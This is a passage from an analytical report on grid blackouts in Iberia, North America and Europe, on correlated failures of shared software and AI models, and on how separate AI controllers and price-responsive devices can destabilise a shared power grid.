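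Coordination failed mainly between Spain's grid operator and the power plants in its own area. Bialek (2026) notes that conventional plants faced no penalty for failing to provide voltage support, and only ten were providing it dynamically that day, few of them in the south. EPRI adds that the operator's staff made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and cited market order as an obstacle to bringing on more plants in the south. EPRI's criticism of the operator deserves some caution, because its review draws on the panel's earlier factual report and was funded by Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many Spanish power plants.

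Portugal lost power because its grid was tightly coupled to Spain's. No Portuguese plant had disconnected before 12:33:18, but eleven seconds later the whole country had lost power. Relays on the lines to France stopped the cascade from spreading further north. The rest of Europe could easily do without Spain's exports, which had totalled only about 5 GW, including the share going to Portugal.

Spain restarted its grid with power sent over the same border lines from France and Morocco, and with plants that can start without outside supply. Several regions failed to restart from their own plants and needed power from neighbouring zones. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 12:22 am and Spain's at about 4 am. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last customers waited around 17 hours for power.

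The panel recommends that all operators in Continental Europe share detailed grid models and work together to improve the damping of swings. Transmission operators, distribution companies and power producers would hold regular emergency drills together and train for restoration at least every three years. The panel also wants a standing agreement on data because, as Gouverneur reports, investigators had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. It recommends that Spain adopt the common 420-kilovolt limit and that operators make shunt reactors switch automatically. These recommendations would give operators more shared rules and data but leave their control rooms separate. They are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether they are followed.

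### What one controller or more separation would have changed

The 2006 blackout provides the strongest case for central control. A single operator for northern Germany would have had both relay settings in one database and wouldn't have needed to tell anyone about the new switching time. It would still have had to run the N-1 calculation, which E.ON Netz could have done but didn't.

In 2003, MISO was supposed to have a wider view of the grid than FirstEnergy, but the program meant to provide it wasn't working. Putting the utilities of Ohio and its neighbours under one control room would have removed the problem of who had to call whom, but made the whole area depend on one set of tools. An AI operator could have spotted the danger after the first line was lost, and so could an ordinary N-1 program running on correct data.

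The 2025 blackout is weak evidence for concentrated control, because mainland Spain already had one transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, and the failure began inside its area. The most direct remedy was faster local equipment. According to EPRI, France's operator has automatic switching on about half of its comparable devices. The automatic ones respond to the voltage at their own substation without waiting for a control room.

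Separating regional grids protected France in 2025 and New England in 2003, but it has not always prevented blackouts. In September 2003, a line failed in Switzerland, the lines linking Italy to the rest of Europe then disconnected, and an almost complete blackout of Italy followed, according to the *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) by Italy's regulator, AEEG. Italy had been importing about a quarter of its power that night. When Western Europe was separated in 2006, it lost less than 5 per cent of its power, and most of its customers kept their supply.

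An island's chances of keeping its power on therefore depend heavily on how much power it was importing and whether its own plants stay connected. This is also why operators hesitate to cut lines early. EPRI finds that protection on border lines has generally limited the spread of disturbances in Europe, but it calls deliberately isolating a region with excessive voltage very risky. Operators have to prepare for planned islanding long in advance, as discussed later in this report.

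### Do larger grids have larger blackouts?

Researchers use long records and simulations to study whether larger grids are riskier in general, because three blackouts are too few to show this. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman, Dobson and colleagues (2004) examined 15 years of North American records. Large blackouts were far more common than they would have been if failures were independent. The frequency of blackouts fell roughly as a power of their size.

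If blackouts of 10,000 MW are one-tenth as common as those of 1,000 MW, the two sizes cut off the same amount of demand over time. If the larger blackouts also cost more per megawatt, because water pumps and telephone networks run out of backup power, then the larger blackouts make up most of the total risk.

In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) then asked how this risk changes with grid size. They used a simulation in which demand varies from day to day and lines sometimes fail at random. After each failure, a program adjusts the power plants to serve as much demand as possible. Lines that are still overloaded may fail too, and the program readjusts the plants until the failures stop. Over simulated years, demand grows and engineers strengthen the lines that took part in blackouts.

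Small grids in this model benefited from growing, because a larger grid has more ways to make up for a lost plant or line. Beyond several hundred nodes, the added risk of very large blackouts outweighed this benefit. That number doesn't translate directly into a recommended size for a real grid, since modellers can represent one city as a single node or as fifty. The model also leaves out voltage and frequency, so it can reproduce a cascade of overloaded lines like that of 2003, but not a blackout like the Iberian one.

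*Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) uses an abstract model to study the links between two grids. Grains of load land on random nodes. When a node has as many grains as it has links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. In the main version, every node has three links inside its own network and a probability *p* of having one link to the other network.

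A few cross-links made large cascades less likely, because each network could pass some of its load to the other. With more links, more cascades spread into each network from the other. The links also raised the total load the system could hold, which led to larger cascades. The risk of a large cascade in one network was lowest when roughly one node in thirteen had a cross-link (*p* ≈ 0.075). Brummitt and colleagues found similar trade-offs on a layout based on two real, connected power grids.

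The toppling model's finding that an optimum exists is more credible than the exact value it gives. In a real grid, power from a failed line doesn't only move to the next node. It can overload a line hundreds of kilometres away, as it did in 2006. Real operators can also reduce a transfer before anything fails, which the model doesn't include.

### Linking grids and merging control rooms

Both simulations concern physical connections, and neither tests how many controllers a grid should have. The model Brummitt and colleagues used has no controller. In the model Carreras, Newman and Dobson used, one program with perfect information adjusts every plant, whatever the size of the grid. Their result favours smaller grids, but it can't support federated control because the large and small grids they compared were under equally concentrated control.

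The area a grid operator controls can differ from the area a blackout can spread across. The Southwest Power Pool, for example, operates in two interconnections, and a cascade can't easily pass from one to the other. In continental Europe, dozens of operators share one synchronous grid, so a cascade can spread from one operator's area to another's.

Cutting lines between regions removes paths for a cascade, but the regions also lose shared reserves and help with restarting. Merging control rooms leaves those paths in place. It could prevent misunderstandings like those of 2006, but it would also remove a neighbouring operator that runs separate calculations and can object. RWE, the neighbouring operator in 2006, began giving warnings almost half an hour before the grid split, but they came too late.

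A direct test would keep the lines of a model grid fixed and vary how many controllers run it, what data each receives and whether they use the same software.

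## Failures that hit every user of the same software or model

The blackouts of 2003, 2006 and 2025 spread over power lines, so they could reach only the places those lines connected. A common-mode failure comes from a flaw that several systems share, so it can hit all of them without a power line between them. The grids of Texas and Germany have no electrical connection, but if both control rooms ran the same faulty program, both grids could fail in the same minute.

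In January 2025, a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists such shared failures among the systemic risks of AI. It warns that if critical sectors come to rely on a few general-purpose models, a flaw in one model could disrupt many sectors at once. The warning is based mainly on the small number of companies that can build leading models. More direct evidence comes from software that already runs on millions of machines and from experiments on whether different programs make the same mistakes.

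### Four ways to fail together

Of these failures, a bad update spreads fastest. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input when the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read invalid memory. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows too. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand.

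The computers that crashed were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The damage was large because many organisations with critical work had chosen the same product. Computers with another company's security software kept running, and there was no known blackout. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. It later introduced staged releases, which make a shared tool safer without the need to replace it. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

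Such failures can also come from a shared vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder into every copy of a product. The product can work normally for years until someone exploits the flaw. In 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three large makers of solar equipment, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some could have let an attacker take control of inverters.

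A shared blind spot is harder to detect, because every copy seems to be working. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for AI agents that are built on similar models and fail on the same inputs. It can happen even when each model is accurate on average, as Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically. If a rare situation makes up a share *s* of all cases, the chance that *n* training records contain no example of it is

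(1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose a certain disturbance appears in one of every 1,000 records. A set of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example, and a set of 5,000 has a 0.7 per cent chance. Ten models trained on a set with no example may all fail when the disturbance comes, and retraining them on the same records won't help. Operators could make a missing example less likely by pooling their records, and they could still train different models on the pool.

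The last route is a supplier outage. The supplier's servers may stop, as in the cloud and telecom outages described later, or the company may go bankrupt or revoke a licence. The effect depends on what the equipment can do without the supplier. When an attack disabled the satellite operator Viasat's modems in February 2022, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote access to 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 GW, but the turbines kept running automatically.

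### Solar inverters

Today the grid is most exposed to a few suppliers through solar power. Most new inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor them and update their software. The manufacturer can often use the same connection to change their settings or switch them off.

The European Solar Manufacturing Council, a trade association, estimated in 2025 that inverters made in China serve more than 200 GW of Europe's solar capacity. The EU had about 338 GW in total at the end of 2024, according to SolarPower Europe, a larger association. DNV, a consultancy that studied the risk for SolarPower Europe, concluded that losing control of even 3 GW, the loss that ENTSO-E uses as its standard test, could significantly affect the European grid. It found more than a dozen manufacturers, including Western ones, that each control well over 3 GW.

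The council represents European manufacturers, who would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. But a bad update from a German manufacturer would disconnect inverters just as quickly as one from a Chinese manufacturer. Capacity also overstates the power at risk, since panels produce nothing at night and some inverters are offline.

Suppose a manufacturer has 50 GW of solar equipment connected, which is producing 20 GW on a sunny afternoon. If an update switched it all off, frequency on the earlier example's 300 GW system would fall at about 0.4 Hz per second. It would reach 49 Hz, where operators start disconnecting customers, in 2.4 seconds. The panels might belong to millions of households and thousands of companies, but they would all stop supplying power at once.

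No manufacturer is known to have caused a blackout this way. In November 2024, however, inverters in the United States and elsewhere were disabled from China, according to Reuters, which could not establish how many. The incident led to a commercial dispute between the manufacturer Deye and its American partner Sol-Ark.

### What a small shared cause does to the odds

The earlier example of forty regional operators compared fully independent models with a single shared one. Most real tools are somewhere in between. Safety engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each of n tools fails with probability p, then

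P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that all the tools fail independently. The table applies the formula to ten regions, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure on a given day.

| β | Average number of regions failing | Chance that three or more fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent tools) | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10⁻²⁰ |
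| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 (one shared tool) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As in the earlier example, only the average stays the same. If a tenth of failures come from a shared cause, the chance of losing all ten regions rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about one in a thousand. Engineers commonly assume that this fraction, β, is between 1 and 10 per cent for redundant hardware.

With β at 0.1, the chance that all tools fail is 0.00108 with two tools and 0.00100 with ten. An operator with two tools should therefore spend nearly all of its money on making them more different from each other rather than on buying a third.

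Nobody could verify the 10⁻²⁰ in the top row, because 10²⁰ trials at one per second would take three trillion years. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to claims about critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Independence can be tested at ordinary failure rates, and the results are mostly discouraging.

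### Separately written programs

In multi-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every version had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million more.

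Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that the experiment's statistics imply if failures were independent. On more than half of those inputs at least three programs failed, and on two inputs eight did. Using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared faults, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

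One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This was an easy mistake for a person to make, even though the specification was clear on this point.

Some advocates of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment has limits that its designers acknowledged from the start. Most of the students had little professional experience, the longest program had only 1,004 lines, and the result applies to one problem.

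*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI coding agents as the programmers. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 opening tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Here too, many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

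Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, so voting removed the failures peculiar to one bad program. But 32 per cent of the groups still failed on some inputs, typically around 416, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on the same inputs.

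*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test, in which twelve models were given 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, which is 44 per cent of the gain possible with independent failures. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

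### Language models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

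Models from the same developer agreed more often, but in the set of 71, accuracy had a larger effect. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, and 5 to 6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. An operator that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than it expects. It may also not know that models from different companies behave alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

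Agreement of this kind doesn't prove that the models have a common origin, because a question may contain a tempting wrong answer. The reason for the agreement matters little to someone relying on a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) describes a legal test in which at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

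Forecasting is closer to what AI does for grids. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. This figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who always said about 50 per cent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, although neither had made a distinctive mistake. The three models are also several generations old.

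### What carries over to grid models

The results of these experiments apply most directly to control-room advisers such as eGridGPT, which contain a general language model. Two advisers from different companies could easily misread the same unusual alarm in the same way. None of the experiments tested a model that forecasts wind or calculates power flows.

For other grid models the case is less direct, but the main cause of joint failure doesn't depend on language. Some situations are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, puts this in a formula for a program that makes mistakes and a second one that should catch them. If b is the chance of a mistake in a given situation and t the chance that the checker misses it, the share of situations in which a mistake gets through is

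average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both programs. Suppose one hour in a hundred is hard, because of a storm or an unusual set of outages. In those hours, an AI adviser gives dangerous advice half the time, and the AI that checks it misses half of the dangerous advice. In all other hours, each fails 0.5 per cent of the time. Each then has an average failure rate of about 1 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10,000 hours, but in this example they do so about once in 400. This can happen even if the two programs share no code, as long as both fail more often during storms.

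Grid models also share inputs. Wind forecasts from competing suppliers usually start from the same few public weather models. Developers train many grid foundation models on simulated grids because real data are scarce. If two developers use the same simulator, both their models will inherit its errors about how inverters behave. Common rules can also make different products fail together. The small wind plants that disconnected in 2006 were subject to the same 49.5 Hz threshold, so buying from more manufacturers wouldn't have helped.

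Grid operators have an advantage over people who ask a language model about law, because they can check many of an AI's answers with a conventional calculation. Ghanem argues that changing vendors is weak protection because vendors train on overlapping data, whereas a deterministic check isn't prone to the same errors as a learned model. A power-flow calculation will reveal an overloaded line even if the AI's schedule looks plausible. But such calculations reveal only the problems they cover, and the Spanish grid passed its N-1 calculations on the morning of the 2025 blackout.

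The operators of a synchronous area could measure the correlation directly by running several suppliers' models on the same recorded disturbances and counting how often the models fail together, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs.

### The case for one common tool

If different tools fail together anyway, sharing one good tool may be better, since many customers can pay for more testing than a single customer can. Every operator would also benefit when any of them reported a fault.

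How much more reliable a shared tool must be than separate tools depends on β. If separate tools each fail with probability p, they all fail together with a probability of about βp. A shared tool matches this only if its own failure probability is βp or less. With β at 0.1, it must fail a tenth as often as each separate tool, which would take a lot of testing to achieve. With β at 0.5, failing half as often is enough. The evidence that AI models share errors therefore also weakens the case for diverse tools, because supposedly different tools that fail together provide little protection for their cost.

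Extra testing may not remove the most dangerous faults, though. One possible explanation Knight and Leveson give for their results is that testing catches faults peculiar to one program but misses common faults, because testers may share the misunderstandings behind them.

A common tool is also quicker to repair. In 2015 the manufacturer Enphase changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters in Hawaii over the internet in one day, so that they would stay connected during larger disturbances. Germany had a similar problem because its rules had required solar systems to disconnect as soon as frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. A single disturbance on a sunny day could have removed far more than 3 GW of generation. The systems came from many manufacturers and mostly had no remote connection, so technicians had to visit around 300,000 of them, which took years. But Enphase's remote connection could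 also have delivered a bad update just as quickly. CrowdStrike's customers also found that a central repair doesn't reach machines that can't start.

If everyone used one tool, auditors would have less to examine and investigators could trace a failure to its source more easily. But operators would lose the check that comes from comparing the results of different tools while they are running. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their results differ too much. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red when the results of two programs differed. A grid can't stop like a train, but when two tools give different results, a control room can keep the last safe schedule and call a person.

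### A defence of monoculture, and whether it applies to grids

AI researchers use the farming term "monoculture" for a situation in which everyone makes a certain kind of decision with the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against most of the usual objections. Their main example is hiring, where critics worry that if every company uses the same algorithm, an applicant it ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the companies use one algorithm or ninety. Someone who loses a job to a better-ranked applicant can still get the next, because that applicant is no longer available.

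Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that many algorithms together have more information than one. They respond that a single algorithm, called an ensemble, can combine many others. In their simulations, companies choose among 1,000 candidates whose true quality they can only estimate. Results were worst when all the companies relied on one estimate, clearly better when each company had its own, and slightly better still when all of them used the average of everyone's estimates. The last arrangement is still a monoculture, since every company uses the same average, but it draws on all the separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it is always practical, because someone has to pay to build all the separate algorithms.

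The argument about jobs doesn't apply to power grids. When one applicant misses out on a job, another gets it, but a blackout in one region doesn't give anyone else more electricity. Hiring also leaves the same number of people without jobs every time, while the number of regions that fail with a shared grid tool may be zero on most days and ten on one.

The harm from a grid failure grows faster than the number of regions that fail. If a bad schedule leaves each failed region 1.5 GW short, reserves of 3 GW can cover two regions at once but not three. Three or more of the ten regions fail on about one day in 9,000 if their tools are independent, but on one day in 100 if they share a tool. A shared fault also makes restarting harder. In 2025 Spain drew on France and Morocco to restart its grid, which it could not have done if the same fault had shut down all three.

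Hiring and grid control also differ in timing. A rejected applicant can try again because companies hire one after another, or at least hire again the next year. The regions of a synchronous area may have only seconds to respond, and a better schedule an hour later can't undo a blackout.

Hedden and Raghavan also rely on market forces. A company that finds good applicants whom the common algorithm overlooks can hire them, so companies have a reason to look for new information. They cite a result that, when companies can choose freely, the total value is at least half of the best possible. The incentive is weaker for a grid operator, which pays the whole cost of using a different tool while its neighbours get much of the benefit, a smaller chance that the whole continent fails together. There is also no reason to expect that minimum to hold for blackouts, where the third failure can do much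 more damage than the first two.

Another objection, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling, is that monoculture leads to too little experimentation. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely than one large group that shared everything to discover which of two options was better. Similarly, if some grid operators use different forecasting models, all of them could learn which works best in a storm.

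The ensemble argument applies best here, at least for forecasts. If ten forecasts each have a typical error of 300 MW and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 95 MW. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 222 MW. This is still better than any single forecast if the forecasts are about equally good. In the Colombian law test, the models were not equally good, and their vote did worse than the best model.

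But an accurate ensemble can still crash. If one company averages the ten forecasts and sends the result to every control room, a bad update to its averaging program will affect all of them, however diverse the forecasting models are. Operators can avoid this by receiving the forecasts separately and averaging them on their own computers. Each operator then gets almost all of the ensemble's accuracy, and a fault in one operator's averaging program affects only that operator's control room.

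## How separate AI controllers can destabilise a grid they share

Diverse tools protect a grid against a single bad update or shared blind spot, but they don't ensure that its controllers work well together. Under federated control, two AI systems can each work as designed and pass every test alone, yet still destabilise the grid when they respond to the same disturbance or to each other.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this problem "destabilising dynamics": AI systems that adapt to one another can create unintended feedback loops. A system that works well locally may contribute to serious harm across a network, and developers can miss this because they mostly test AI systems in isolation. Hammond and colleagues list power grids among the places where this could happen, but acknowledge that most research so far concerns small, abstract games.

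Regions that use ADMM are less likely to destabilise the grid they share, because they follow one agreed procedure and compare plans before acting. The risk is greater when controllers act first and learn what the others did only from the state of the grid.

### Several controllers correcting the same error

Imagine that a grid is short by e megawatts. Each of n controllers measures the whole shortage and, at every step, corrects a fraction g of it. The shortage at the next step is

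e_next = (1 − n · g) · e

With g = 0.8, one controller removes 80 per cent of the error at each step. Two controllers overshoot, but the error still shrinks. Three turn a 100 MW shortage into a 140 MW surplus, then a 196 MW shortage, then a 274 MW surplus. Each controller is making the correction that worked when it was alone, so an engineer who tested them one by one would not find the problem.

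If n controllers each correct a fraction g of the same error at every step, the error shrinks only if n · g is below 2, so forty controllers would each have to correct less than 5 per cent of it per step. Using area control error avoids this problem because each operator corrects only its own area's shortfall. Over-correction is more likely where many companies respond to a problem that none of them is individually responsible for.

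Belgium's grid operator, Elia, publishes a price every minute and encourages companies to depart from their schedules when this helps to balance the grid. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) uses market data from 2023 to simulate what would happen if more batteries responded to this price. Each simulated battery discharges at full power above one price and charges at full power below another, without accounting for its own effect on the price.

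With 200 MW of these batteries, Elia's balancing costs fell by about 12.5 per cent. With more, the batteries increasingly overshot, and Elia had to pay for reserves to counteract them. At 450 MW and above, its costs were higher than with no added batteries. The owners still made money, so they had no financial reason to stop. Setting the batteries to three different levels of risk tolerance, and therefore different price thresholds, did not prevent the overshoot.

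The simulation leaves out reserves from neighbouring countries and activates reserves once a minute, whereas Elia recalculates them every four seconds. The 450 MW threshold is therefore uncertain, but the incentive problem doesn't depend on the exact number.

### Many devices reacting to one price

Electricity prices can synchronise devices that don't communicate with each other. If electricity is cheapest at 3 am, every smart charger on an hourly tariff can save its owner money by charging the car then. A home charger can draw 11 kilowatts, more than the peak demand of a typical single-family house, so a few dozen cars charging together can overload a neighbourhood transformer.

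Hirth (2026), in *Smart charging without rebound peaks*, simulated 100 German households on one local grid. Half had cars that charged when prices were low and could sell power back. When he fixed prices in advance, peak demand rose by 260 per cent, after adjustment for the extra electricity the cars used. When he let charging raise the price in cheap hours, the cars spread out their charging and the peak rose by only 5 per cent. Of 38 earlier simulations he reviewed, 34 had fixed the prices, so they probably exaggerated the problem. In *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), home batteries raised the peak by 83 per cent with fixed prices and lowered it by 6 per cent with responsive ones.

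Both results assume that the market correctly anticipates how customers' devices will respond. Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that electricity retailers don't yet anticipate how cars will respond. Predicting the response is especially hard if the devices are identical. When two night hours cost the same, battery owners have no reason to prefer either, but if one becomes slightly cheaper, all the batteries charge in that hour. Retailers who foresee this buy more power for that hour, which makes it the most expensive, and the charging shifts back to the other hour. The forecast can keep switching between the two hours indefinitely.

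Differences between batteries help because the batteries don't all switch at the same price. Concentrated control can also help. Hirth points out that a company with the right to schedule its customers' batteries can divide the charging between the two hours.

A national price does little to limit peaks in local grids where electric cars are concentrated. When Hirth put the same high share of cars in only a quarter of the local grids, peaks there rose by about three-quarters, even with prices that responded to demand. A randomised British trial in his review of home batteries covered 708 installations at low-income households on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 am. The households' imports from the grid peaked at 2 am, about 40 per cent above the old evening peak. The tariff's hours were fixed, so the trial shows how strongly devices can synchronise when the price doesn't respond to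 them.

### Fast controllers beside slow ones

The layers of conventional grid control, from governors to dispatch, work at different speeds, so each can mostly assume that the faster ones have already settled. AI controllers that operate batteries could act at any of these speeds and make that assumption unreliable.

For example, a conventional program detects a 200 MW shortage and signals power plants to raise their output over five minutes. An AI-controlled battery covers the whole shortage within a second. If the battery reduces its output as the plants catch up, supply continues to match demand. If it keeps discharging, the grid ends up with a 200 MW surplus, and the slower program signals the plants to lower their output again.

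A slow controller may also fail to detect what the fast ones are doing. Suppose that a grid is short by 100 MW and has 300 MW of batteries, which respond to a price that is two minutes old. They all discharge, creating a 200 MW surplus. Two minutes later they respond to the resulting low price by charging, which creates a 400 MW shortage. The grid swings by 600 MW every two minutes, but its average shortage is still 100 MW, so a controller that measures only the average would not detect the swings.

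Bruninx and colleagues found this pattern in the Belgian simulation, where the published price also arrives two minutes late. As they added batteries, minute-by-minute imbalances grew, but the 15-minute averages hardly changed. Belgium settles payments on those averages, so companies can cause large swings within a 15-minute period without paying for them.

Financial markets had a comparable failure on May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found high-frequency trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. They also cite mathematical models in which a few fast elements suddenly shift a slow system, though they caution that it isn't clear how well these models describe real systems. A grid operator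 can't suspend demand while people investigate, the way an exchange can suspend trading.

### The price of anarchy

Game theorists measure what uncoordinated decisions cost with the price of anarchy. For electricity users, *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2017) defines it as

price of anarchy = cost of the worst Nash equilibrium / lowest possible cost

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. A value of 1 means the lack of coordination does not worsen the outcome.

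*The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (2026) applies the price of anarchy to a battery that maximises its own profit. A two-hour example with a perfectly efficient battery shows why profit and public benefit differ. Demand is 50 MW at night and 150 MW in the evening, and the price in dollars per megawatt-hour equals demand in megawatts. Moving 50 MW from the evening to the night equalises demand and cuts generating costs from $12,500 to the minimum of $10,000. But this also equalises prices, so the battery's owner earns nothing. The owner earns most by moving only 25 MW, which leaves costs at $10,625 and gives a price of anarchy of 1.06.

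If four competing owners shared the battery capacity, they would move 40 MW in total. Costs would be $10,100, and the price of anarchy would fall to 1.01. More owners bring the result closer to the optimum here because each has less power over the price. *An Extended Mean Field Game for Storage in Smart Grids* (2017) also reports a price of anarchy close to 1 for two similar zones with separately managed batteries, although customers without batteries saved 7 per cent under a central planner, compared with 5 per cent under separate management.

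These losses are small, but they arise even though the players in such models make good decisions. AI could improve customers' decisions without improving their cooperation, and *Incentive Mechanisms to Prevent Efficiency Loss of Non-Profit Utilities* (2019) suggests using the price of anarchy to study technology of this kind.

### RAND's simulation

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid on which more and more players adopt AI, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND. They adapted a game that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. The players are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much customer demand to take on. Generators have costs and aggregators get benefits, but all face a penalty if total supply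 and demand don't match.

At each step, the program cuts some players off from communication at random and picks one player to reconsider its action. If that player is still connected, it chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′))

where u is the payoff, the sum covers all the actions the player can consider, and T determines how strongly it prefers better ones. If there are two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, a player with T = 1 picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time, and a player with T = 5 does so 0.7 per cent of the time. Bad choices are rare at high T, but they never become impossible.

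Tapia and colleagues gave the AI players one advantage at a time.

| Advantage | How the model represents it | Effect of wider adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | AI players consider every action, others only those close to their current one | More runs fall into a much worse stable state |
| Speed | AI players get more turns | No such fall |
| Reliability | AI players are half as likely to lose communication | No such fall |
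| Better choices | AI players have a higher T | No such fall |

The simulations used 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI players of each type, with 50 runs of 1,000 steps per setting. The welfare score is total benefits minus costs and penalties, and its best value is close to zero. With one wide-choice AI player of each type, the score climbed slowly to about −15,000. With three, it reached about −16,000 much faster and stayed there. With six or more, some runs dropped towards a stable state at about −4.5 million, and more runs did so as the number of AI players grew.

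Occasional large mistakes caused the instability. A player with a wide choice of moves could mistakenly change its output or demand drastically, and the next player often couldn't compensate. The next player might be a generator when only an aggregator could help, might not be allowed to move far enough, or might also make a mistake. Players limited to small moves made only small mistakes, which others could correct, so they stabilised the grid as long as they were in the majority.

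When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI players to small moves as well, the runs settled at about −970,000. This avoided the worst state, but the loss was still roughly 65 times as large as with one AI player of each type and a wide choice of moves. They suggest that a wider but still limited range might do better, but they didn't test one.

This is weak evidence about real AI. RAND issued the working paper without formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original results. Wang and colleagues had found only a stable state far below zero, while the RAND version also had a better but fragile state near zero. Tapia and colleagues could not determine why.

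The original game also lets every player consider every action, an ability RAND reserves for AI. In RAND's version of that game, runs also drifted into the worse state, and none recovered. The finding is therefore about players, human or machine, that can make large and partly random moves. A better AI might have a wide choice of actions and make far fewer mistakes, but the paper doesn't report testing that. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so a low score doesn't mean a blackout.

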